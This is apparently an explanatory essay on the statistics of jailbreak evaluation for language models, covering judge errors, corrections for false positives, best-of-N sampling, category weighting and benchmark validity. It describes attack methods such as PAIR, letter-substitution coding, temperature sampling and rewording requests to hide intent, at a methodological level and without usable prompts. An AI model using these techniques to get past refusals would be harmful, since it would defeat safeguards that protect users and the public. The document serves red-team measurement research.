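For PAIR, the attack in which a second model revises the prompt, the same three judges reported success rates of 52%, 7% and 78%. PAIR ranked second of seven attacks under Llama Guard (52%) and sixth under Qwen3 (7%). Luo and colleagues note that Llama Guard also guided several of the attack searches. Such a search may favor answers that Llama Guard flags, whether or not they would help anyone.

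A judge that does well on ordinary harmful text may do worse on answers produced by an attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on human-labelled answers, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack. Many of the judges did little better than guessing, and their accuracy depended heavily on which model had produced the answers. Luo and colleagues saw a similar dependence, with Llama Guard and Qwen3 agreeing on 87% of the disguised requests when Llama answered but only 66% when Mistral did.

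### What errors do to the rate

Once the two error rates are known, their effect on the ASR follows from simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the true rate, the share of answers that really are failures. Among *N* answers there are *aN* real failures, and the detector flags a fraction TPR of them. There are (1 − *a*)*N* harmless answers, and it flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by *N* gives the expected rate:

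ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

This rate is counted by answers. For a rate counted by goals, the error rates must describe the detector's verdict on a whole set of attempts, which can be much less accurate than its verdict on one answer.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe models look different. Both models fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the measured failure rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other.

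Their figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for model A. Out of 100 answers, it flags 38 of the 50 real failures and 8 of the 50 harmless answers, for a total of 46. For model B, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, so it flags 45 real failures and 15 harmless answers, for a total of 60. The judge gets 80 answers right for each model, but its errors are mostly missed failures for A and mostly false alarms for B. Publishing its accuracy, even separately for each model, would not reveal this difference.

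Detector errors do vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors as a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that judges favor text from their own model. Errors can also vary between attacks. An attack that adds nonsense to the prompt may produce a nonsense response, which some judges count as a success.

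### When failures are rare

False positives matter most when a model rarely fails. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are real failures, and the detector finds 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The scan reports 585 findings, about 85% of them false, so the measured failure rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate.

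If the model's true failure rate doubled to 2%, the scan would report 6.7%, a rise of less than one point that a developer might dismiss as noise. The scan would report 5% even if the model never failed.

The same detector works quite well on an unsafe model. With a true rate of 50%, it reports 47.5%, and only about 5% of the findings are false. So detectors tend to become less useful as models become safer. Even an FPR of 1% would matter a great deal for a reported rate as low as Gray Swan's 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

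Standard quality scores can hide this. Garak ranks detectors by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, and rates anything above 0.8 as excellent. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and harmless answers, the detector in this example would have a precision of about 95% and an F1 of 0.92. In the scan with rare failures, its precision is 15%, even though its error rates are the same, because harmless answers make up a much larger share of the scan. Estimating the effect on a scan requires the TPR and FPR. In Garak's results file, the TPR is listed as the recall for hits, and the FPR is one minus the recall for passes.

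### Correcting the rate

The formula can be solved for the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the rare-failure example, the corrected rate is (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), which gives the true 1%. Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for evaluations where an LLM is the judge. A tester first has people label a sample of answers, called a calibration set, to estimate the judge's error rates. The confidence interval for the corrected rate should include the uncertainty in those estimates as well as in the scan.

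The correction fails when the TPR equals the FPR, because the denominator is then zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly rules out this case. Such a detector flags real failures and harmless answers at the same rate, so its count contains no information about the true rate. When the TPR and FPR are close, the correction can be calculated, but it magnifies errors. With a gap of ten percentage points, a one-point error in the ASR becomes a ten-point error in the result. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the variance.

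When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated FPR can badly distort the corrected failure rate, even with a good detector. Suppose the tester estimates the 5% FPR from 500 harmless answers labelled by people. The 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way. If the FPR is really 3%, the corrected failure rate is 3.3%. If it is 7%, the corrected rate is negative, which is impossible. The tester can report a negative rate as zero, but it means that the scan can't distinguish this model from one that never fails.

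*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against comparing models using one set of error rates when the judge errs differently on each. If the tester calibrates the judge on pooled answers from the two equally safe models from Chouldechova and colleagues, the average TPR is 83% and the average FPR is 23%. The correction then turns 46% into 38% and 60% into 62%, which widens the difference from 14 points to 23 when the true difference is zero. Calibrating the judge separately for each model would give 50% for both, but it requires twice as much labelling, and more still if the errors also vary by attack.

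The calibration set must also resemble the scan. Error rates measured on clear-cut answers, like those that Brokman and colleagues kept, will probably be too low for a scan full of ambiguous ones. The labellers must also use the tester's definition of failure. If they count every answer without a refusal as a failure, the keyword rule will appear very accurate and the correction will leave its 96% nearly unchanged.

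When a scan produces few findings, the tester can avoid much of this distortion by reading all of them. In the rare-failure example, that means reading 585 answers instead of 10,000 and keeping the 90 that are real, for a rate of 0.9%. This removes the false positives without requiring an estimate of the FPR. Gao recommends a similar correction, in which testers estimate the judge's precision from a human-labelled sample. The ten failures that the detector missed can turn up only if someone also reads a sample of the answers that passed.

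## How attempts and categories are added together

The tester has to combine thousands of verdicts into a rate, and the method chosen can reverse a ranking even when every verdict is correct. One bad answer in fifty tries might count as a successful attack or as a 2% failure rate. A category with 2,852 prompts might count more than one with 41, or the two might count equally.

### When two rates can be compared

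Chouldechova and colleagues start with the example of a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, researchers treat these percentages as estimates of survival rates in a wider population so that they can draw conclusions about future patients. But nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.

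Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each rate measures its quantity accurately, which is measurement validity. Detector errors reduce validity. If one tester allows a single try per request and another allows hundreds, the comparison lacks conceptual coherence even with a perfect detector.

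To pin down what a rate estimates, they ask testers to write out a threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion defines which answers count as failures. It describes the verdict of an ideal expert, and the detector only approximates that expert.
- The distribution of goals describes which harmful requests matter and how often each kind comes up. The scan's prompts are supposed to be a sample from it.
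- The conditions cover what the attacker knows, can change and can spend.

For the garden center's chatbot, a failure might be any answer that reveals the new plant, and the goals might be the questions that customers and rival growers would plausibly ask. The conditions might be an anonymous chat window that closes after twenty messages. A scan that tries each question 392 times and adjusts the model's temperature simulates an attack that would not happen under these conditions.

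The tester also needs a rule for combining the verdicts on single answers into a verdict on each goal. Two tests can produce comparable rates without using identical procedures. For example, a Canadian company that tests for toxic language needs different prompts in English and French, but the two rates can be comparable if both tests apply the same definition of toxicity.

### One success in many tries

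Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392, although the model is equally safe in all three cases.

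The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. In 2023, Generation Exploitation's developers reported a success rate of 89% for their attack, against 31% for GCG, the attack that adds a computed string of nonsense text. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Its developers collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model chose the most promising answer, and a classifier judged it. GCG refined its string over 500 steps but got only one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two rates don't show which attack is more effective. They suggest it would have been fairer to give GCG 392 tries too, using the strings from its intermediate steps.

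They then collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting to check whether the settings mattered. For the 13B chat model, the share of individual answers that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

The average did not show that successes were spread differently across requests at higher temperatures. Many requests succeeded less often than before, while others that had almost never succeeded began to do so occasionally. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% both for a single answer and after 49 tries. If each of the 100 requests instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the single-answer rate is still 20%, but the rate after 49 tries is almost 100%.

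In their last experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues used no jailbreak. They took 160 plain requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks, in which Llama 2 7B Chat had been one of the safest models. In that comparison, plain requests had a success rate of 31%, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. But the plain requests had one answer each, while the jailbreaks had about 50 tries each. With 50 tries each at a temperature of 2.0, the plain requests reached 83% in the new experiment.

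The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable. The temperature of 2.0 is also far above the default of 0.8 in the software that Nguyen and colleagues used, and very random answers may contain nonsense that a judge mistakes for help. Some of the 160 requests also weren't clearly harmful. Still, if a jailbreak gets 50 tries, its wording can be credited only if it beats 50 tries of the unmodified request. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend sampling as many answers to the unmodified request as to the attack, and also reporting its rate for a single try.

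Whether one success in 50 should count depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for a single set of instructions needs only one good answer and a way to recognize it among the bad ones, while someone running an automated fraud scheme needs the model to comply almost every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of how randomness affects jailbreaks, uses a rule closer to the second case and counts a request as broken only if all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt works 80% of the time, five attempts give a rate of 99.97% when one success is enough and 33% when all five must succeed.

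### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Measuring the average success rate once and putting it into the formula avoids testing every request a thousand times, but the result is too high because success rates differ between requests. In the extreme case above, the 20% average would predict near-certain success after 49 tries for all 100 requests, including the 80 that never succeed.

Estimating a separate success rate for each request gives predictions that are too low. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing in all 100 test attempts. If it does, the tester records a rate of zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

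Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the differences between requests by assuming that their success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. When *N* is large, the share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* attempts is then roughly proportional to *N*^(−α). If α is 0.4 and 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, increasing the attempts to 1,000 cuts the remaining 30% to about 12%, so the predicted success rate is about 88%.

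Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. Its predictions from 100 attempts were off from the true rate at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Predictions that used each request's observed rate were off by 12.04 points.

They also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of tries grows. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts, beat random changes to letters and capitals when each had one try against GPT-4.1-mini. The random changes were ahead by the fifteenth try. After 1,000 tries, they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, according to the same judge. Ranking attacks by their success on a single try would therefore mislead anyone worried about an attacker who can try many times.

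However, the Beta curve implies that every request eventually succeeds, so the predicted rate always climbs toward 100%. In another jailbreaking study, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a large share of requests never succeeded in 100 tries, while others succeeded almost every time. A single Beta curve couldn't fit these results, so the researchers added a separate group of requests with a success probability of zero. A forecast for 10,000 tries depends heavily on the assumption that their probability is exactly zero, which 100 tries can't confirm.

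### How much each category counts

Brokman and colleagues' garak results show how weighting can decide a ranking. They divided garak's prompts into four categories and reported a success rate for each. The last two rows below combine those rates in two ways.

| Category | Prompts | Share of prompts | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 802 | 20.3% | 39% | 55% |
| Computed nonsense strings | 41 | 1.0% | 36% | 50% |
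| Context and continuation | 2,852 | 72.3% | 21% | 11% |
| Malicious code | 252 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 65% |
| **All prompts pooled** | 3,947 | 100% | 26.4% | 23.8% |
| **Average of the four categories** | | | 35.5% | 45.3% |

The pooled rate is the sum of each category's rate times its number of prompts, divided by 3,947. Brokman and colleagues list only one number of prompts per category, so this calculation assumes that both models received the same number.

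GPT-4o looks safer than Llama 3 on the pooled rate but less safe on the plain average of the four categories. It did worse in three categories but better on the context and continuation prompts, which try to draw out biases about ethnicity, gender and religion. Those prompts make up almost three quarters of the test. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, GPT-4o comes out ahead whenever context and continuation gets more than about 62% of the total weight.

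The example is weak evidence of which model was safer. The detectors' margins of error in the deciding category were 15.4 points for Llama 3 and 13.2 for GPT-4o, both larger than the ten-point gap between the models.

Neither average is obviously the right one. The pooled rate estimates how often the model fails on a prompt drawn at random from garak's collection, a situation that arises only in a test. It weights each category by its number of prompts, which probably depends more on how easy they were to write or collect than on how much the category matters. The plain average weights all four categories equally, so each nonsense-string prompt counts about 70 times as much as a continuation prompt. Splitting a category in two would double its weight. Grading by the worst result, as garak does for groups of probes, would favor Llama 3 here, with 45.8% against 65%.

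The threat model can guide the choice of category weights. If the goals are the harmful requests that users actually send to a product, each category's weight is its share of those requests, and the combined rate estimates how often the product fails when someone sends one. A scanner doesn't have these shares, but a company may be able to estimate them from its own chatbot's logs.

Comparisons between categories have a similar problem. Llama 3's 45.8% for malicious code and 21% for context and continuation could differ because the model is weaker on code or because the two sets of prompts aren't equally hard, which nobody has checked. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving someone a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If both sets came from real use, the difference would at least show which kind of request gets through more often.

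Small decisions about what to include also change the result. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the keyword rule gave an average success rate of 68.3% across eight attacks and three models. Including the plain requests as a ninth row lowered the average to 62.1%. One of garak's newer tables adds up verdicts, so it counts an answer twice if two detectors score it.

### Sampling error and similar prompts

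A scan uses only some of the possible prompts and collects only some of the model's possible answers. If a model fails 100 of 1,000 independent tests, its observed failure rate is 10%. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would typically vary between repeated samples, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 8% to 12%.

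This calculation requires independent tests, and scan results usually aren't independent. The earlier example had 1,280 answers, five to each of 256 prompts, and a failure rate of 10%. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be 1.6 percentage points. If the five answers to each prompt were always the same, the tester would have only 256 independent results, and the margin would be 3.7 points. Most scans probably fall somewhere in between.

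Prompts can also resemble one another. The garden center's twenty prompts were five questions in four wordings, and a chatbot that withholds the answer to one wording may well withhold it for the others. Earlier researchers had removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the 50 requests that Nguyen and colleagues used, but the 50 still include three requests for ways to hack a government database and three for instructions for making a bomb or another explosive.

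Statisticians call this clustering and correct for it by treating each group of related answers as a unit. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that the corrected standard error can be more than three times the uncorrected one. If the standard error triples, 1,280 answers give only as much precision as about 142 independent ones, a ninth as many.

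A correction of that size can remove the evidence for a ranking. Suppose two models fail on 10% and 13% of 1,280 answers each. If the answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points, so the three-point gap looks real. With standard errors three times as large, the margin is about 7.4 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. More answers to the same prompts would help only a little, so the tester needs more requests that differ from one another.

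### A scan without findings

A model can still produce failures after a scan that finds none. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the largest *p* that would still give no failures at least 5% of the time, so it satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives a bound of about 3% after 100 tests without a failure, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000.

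Garak's bootstrap, which resamples test results to estimate confidence intervals, fails when every test is a pass. Resampling passes can only produce more passes, so the interval runs from zero to zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* points this out for its own results and instead gives an exact upper bound of 3.6%, the two-sided result for 100 tests. The study collected 10,000 answers for each combination of model and attack, but the bound corresponds to the number of requests, which is safer when answers to the same request are related.

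Even if a model fails at most 1% of the time, an attacker who can try repeatedly may have a high chance of success. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure, but an attacker who makes 90 attempts has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that 1,000 attempts would have less than a 10% chance of success, a tester would need about 28,000 independent answers without a failure, and few scans are that large.

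The bound also applies only to failures that the detector can recognize. If the detector catches half of all failures, the bound on the total failure rate doubles. The bound covers only prompts like those in the scan. A thousand clean answers to role-play prompts put an upper bound on the success rate of role-play prompts, but not on that of translated requests or attacks invented later.

### A range of rates for one attack

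Most attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often publish the success rate for a single combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, using many combinations of settings. For PAIR, in which an attacking model revises the prompt, they combined three sets of instructions for that model with one, two or three rounds of revision. The second attack, bijection learning, uses examples to teach the target model a letter-substitution code and then sends the harmful request in that code. They varied the number of examples and the number of letters the code left unchanged.

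| Attack and target | Configurations | Best rate | Mean rate | Requests broken by at least one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues propose two measures to go with the best rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the best and the mean rate, divided by the best rate. It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. For Mistral-7B, it is 0.43 for PAIR and 0.80 for bijection learning. Union Coverage, shown in the last column, is the share of requests broken by at least one configuration. It can be much higher than the best rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best bijection attack broke 17%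 of requests, while the 36 versions together broke 43%.

Researchers have used "Top-1" both for the success rate of the best single configuration and for the share of requests that succeed with at least one configuration. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, a "Top-1 ASR" could be 69% by the first definition or 88% by the second. The best configuration's rate is also likely to be somewhat too high when testers choose that configuration using the same requests they report its score on. Testing it on new requests would correct for this.

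Both proposed measures depend on which configurations the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 bijection attacks never succeeded. Leaving out some of these failures would raise the mean and lower the sensitivity measure without changing the attack. Union Coverage can only grow as researchers add configurations, just as a success rate can only grow with more attempts. Maple and colleagues did not run the best configuration 36 times for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from variety rather than extra attempts.

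The best bijection attack on Mistral-7B shows why a baseline matters. By the paper's definition, it left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request wasn't in code. The paper gives no success rate for plain requests, so the attack's 81% success rate may have little to do with encoding.

Maple and colleagues respond to the objection that the best rate is enough to publish because an attacker will use whatever works best. They accept that the best rate describes the strongest single configuration, but reply that an attacker can switch configurations when one fails, and then the combined coverage is the relevant number. This seems right for an attacker who can retry freely, but less so for one whom the provider blocks after a few suspicious messages. They also say that testing every configuration would often be too expensive, but that researchers who looked for the best one have already run several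 and could publish all those results. Their own evidence comes from small open models because running so many variants on the leading closed models would have cost too much.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest a similar change for attempts, plotting the share of requests broken against the number of tries. The curve would distinguish a model that rarely fails on any one try from one that withstands persistent attackers, and readers could look up the result for the number of tries they consider realistic.

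### The case for a single number

Separate results for more than 190 probes don't by themselves settle whether to release or buy a model. garak's developers give this kind of reason for offering a summary score. They wanted a number that model developers and security staff could both understand and use to compare systems, or results from two dates, quickly. Another argument for such scores is that, without an official formula, readers will combine the results in their heads, with weights that nobody can inspect.

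Nguyen and colleagues object that a single indicator hides the separate things it measures. An attack success rate already combines how far the model complied, how dangerous the answer was, how much effort the attack took and how sensitive the result is to the settings. They would report these separately. garak's score also hides differences between results. The earlier example would still score 3.6 if its tier 1 grades were 5, 3 and 3 instead of 5, 5 and 2. The 2 indicates a serious weakness in one important area, while the two 3s indicate moderate weaknesses in two, and the difference may matter a great deal to a company that depends on one of those areas.

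A single score is easiest to defend as a warning of changes in one system. If it drops between comparable scans, someone can open the full report and find out why. It is much weaker for choosing between systems, because the buyer has to accept weights that someone else picked. Publishing the category rates and prompt counts with the score would largely solve this, because readers could then calculate both averages in the garak example, or another using their own weights. They can't work out the category rates from the averages of 26.4% and 23.8% alone.

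## What a fixed set of probes leaves out

Publishing a rate for each category lets buyers choose their own weights, but a rate is useful only if the category's prompts represent the kind of failure it is named after. In measurement theory this is called content validity, which is how well the items on a test cover what the test is supposed to measure. A probe set can lack content validity from the start, and even a well-chosen set becomes less useful once developers and attackers know what is in it.

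### Harmful prompts that break no rule

The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues sent repeatedly to Llama 2 came from a comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, who had written ten requests for each of 16 forbidden uses drawn from the policies of five companies, including OpenAI and Google. Even without a jailbreak, the success rate was 31% to 52%, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. Either the models were very unsafe, or many of the requests weren't harmful. One adult-content request asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids.

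Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. That policy banned campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. They concluded that complying with one request would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests are questions about whether the model can do something, so a model can answer "yes" without doing it. One request leaves out the word "political", and Llama 3 answered as if it were about a marketing campaign.

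The one clear violation is a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3 refused. A model that refused only this request and answered the other nine could have a success rate of 90% in the category without clearly breaking the policy once. Chu and colleagues had reported a rate above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. The new classification is only one team's reading, and a stricter reader could count all seven borderline requests as violations, but then the rate depends more on how someone reads the policy than on what the model does.

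### Near-copies

A set of clearly harmful prompts can still be a poor sample if many of them repeat one another. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined AdvBench, the collection of 520 requests from which Nguyen and colleagues took their 50 prompts. At a strict similarity threshold, more than 45% of the requests were near-copies of others. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unlike every other request, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at the looser threshold.

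Near-copies among the prompts make a scan without findings less informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely models with different failure rates are to produce such a result. If the 520 prompts are independent, a model with a 0.5% failure rate is about 14 times as likely to pass them all as a model with a 1% rate. If the prompts amount to only 100 different requests, it is about 1.7 times as likely. For failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3 even with 520 independent prompts. A scan without findings can therefore be good evidence about common failures but almost worthless for rare ones. Kaur adds that the prompts must also resemble what the product will receive in use.

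### Why known probes lose value

Developers can train a model on the test prompts, deliberately or by accident. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a team that runs the same benchmark on two versions of a system, unaware that the second version's training data included the benchmark. The comparison is invalid even though the procedure is identical both times.

Models can also learn what test prompts look like without having seen a scan's specific prompts. Requests in AdvBench and HarmBench often contain obvious signs of bad intent, such as asking how to do something "without getting caught", and Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write this way. When they removed these cues and tried to preserve the intent, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench. One language model rewrote the requests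 and another judged the answers, so part of the rise could come from judging errors or from requests that became less harmful when rewritten, though probably not most of it.

Guardrail models, which screen messages before they reach the main model, also do worse on unfamiliar prompts. Young (2025) tested ten of them in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. The accuracy of one of IBM's guardrails fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

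Young suspects that the public prompts had been in the training data, but the experiment can't show this because the two sets differed in other ways. The public set included hundreds of harmless messages, while the new set included only ten. A guardrail that lets too much through would therefore do worse on the new set even if neither set had been in its training data. Many of the new prompts were also disguised as research or business requests, which may make them harder to recognize as harmful.

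A fixed set of probes also stops distinguishing between models once nearly all of them pass. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) report average safety scores of at least 99% in one widely used test framework and 97.5% in another. They generated new prompts from a database of real AI incidents and tested 24 models. The old and new safety rankings agreed on the order of only about half of all pairs of models, as two random rankings would.

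Most of that disagreement came from averaging two different kinds of test and had little to do with the age of the prompts. Seven of the nine older safety tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and the other two measured whether their output contains harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, the rankings agreed on about five pairs in six, so the fixed prompts had kept much of their value for ranking.

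### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Testers write fixed attacks before seeing the system they will test, whereas adaptive attacks are tailored to that system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the results of adaptive attacks on published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

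*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded against several defenses for the small model Qwen3-4B, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases. Running the adaptive attacks on all of them would have cost too much, so they covered only 40, chosen from cases known to be vulnerable. Selecting vulnerable cases may account for part of the gap.

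Kaur points out that an attack provides evidence about safety only if it works more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. A higher success rate therefore doesn't automatically make an attack a better test. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the rates are 90% and 85%, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely. An attack that breaks almost every model proves that the weakness exists, but it is nearly useless for deciding which model to buy.

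Adaptive tests give each model different prompts, but testers can still hold the attacker's resources constant. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that generates its prompts during the run but limits the number of queries. FAR.AI's leaderboard instead measures how much a reliable jailbreak costs. Both approaches make results easier to compare, but a more skilled attacker would still achieve more with the same budget.

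### The MLCommons benchmark

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) keep the set of probes fixed but try to protect it. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and researchers that also runs a general safety benchmark, AILuminate. The jailbreak benchmark covers eight open-weight systems, selected mainly by how often people download them. Three have at most 31 billion parameters, and the other five are larger.

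The test starts from 264 plain harmful requests, called seeds, with 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. To find them, the team ran about 12,000 public practice prompts on 12 systems. It kept prompts that had produced an unsafe answer from at least two systems, and preferred those that most systems had handled safely. Two reviewers then picked requests that were short, direct and easy to turn into jailbreaks. The resulting seeds are useful for an experiment, but they aren't a random sample of harmful requests.

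Each system received the seeds as written and again after the team had transformed them with jailbreak techniques. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave practical help with the harmful act or, for most hazards, if it treated the act as acceptable. The team implemented 12 attacks and reported 11, leaving one out because of a problem with the judge. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The Resilience Gap is the share of safe answers to the plain requests minus the share under attack:

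88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points

Plain requests alone had produced a rate more than half as high as the one under attack. The gap varied a great deal between hazards:

| Hazard | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
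| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| **Overall** | 7.57 | 11.08% | 18.65% |

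The gaps were largest for the hazards that systems refused most reliably at baseline. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks on these hazards had the most refusals to get around. The baselines come from small samples, however. With 24 seeds and eight systems, the 1.56% for violent crimes is three answers out of 192.

The type of attack mattered even more than the hazard. Success rates averaged 35.7% for role-play and template attacks and 32.8% for attacks that put the request inside a structured format. Rates for several other types, including encoded text, were between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. A benchmark with more role-play and less encoding would have shown a larger gap for the same systems.

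The team has not published the attacks, the transformed prompts or the code, partly to prevent misuse and partly so that developers can't train on them. Authorized auditors can see them. This protection is incomplete because the techniques come from published research and other known sources, and the seeds come from a public set that the team plans to replace with a private one. Secrecy also prevents most readers from checking these prompts the way Chouldechova and colleagues checked the 160.

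### The judge's errors

The team tested the judge on 859 answers that people had labelled. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88), but only one reviewer labelled each of the rest.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe would be expected to flag at least that share even for perfectly safe systems, but this one flagged only 18.65% of answers under attack and 11.08% at baseline. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on the benchmark, perhaps because more of the answers were plain refusals.

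The gap is also uncertain, because Maple and colleagues don't give separate error rates for plain and attacked requests. They say answers to attacked requests are harder to judge. If the judge wrongly flagged about eight more answers per hundred for attacked requests than for plain ones, that alone could produce the entire gap. They advise against reading the unsafe rates as precise estimates. They consider the judge stable enough to compare systems, but acknowledge that its errors may differ between them.

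### Three systems that looked safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests, so their Resilience Gaps were negative. In version 0.5, an earlier version of the benchmark, MLCommons found that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in its safety rating. The two versions used different systems, prompts, attacks and judges, so the difference in results doesn't show that models have improved.

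The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems. If every system counts equally, it must have averaged roughly zero for the five larger ones, so the overall average of 7.57 is not typical of either group.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps. A system may have given a harmless answer because it lacked the skill to interpret the transformed request. The judge may have missed harmful content in a disguised answer. Or the system may have refused because it recognized the style of a jailbreak. How the team chose the seeds may also have contributed, since the plain wording of each seed had already produced unsafe answers from at least two systems, and the attacks changed that wording.

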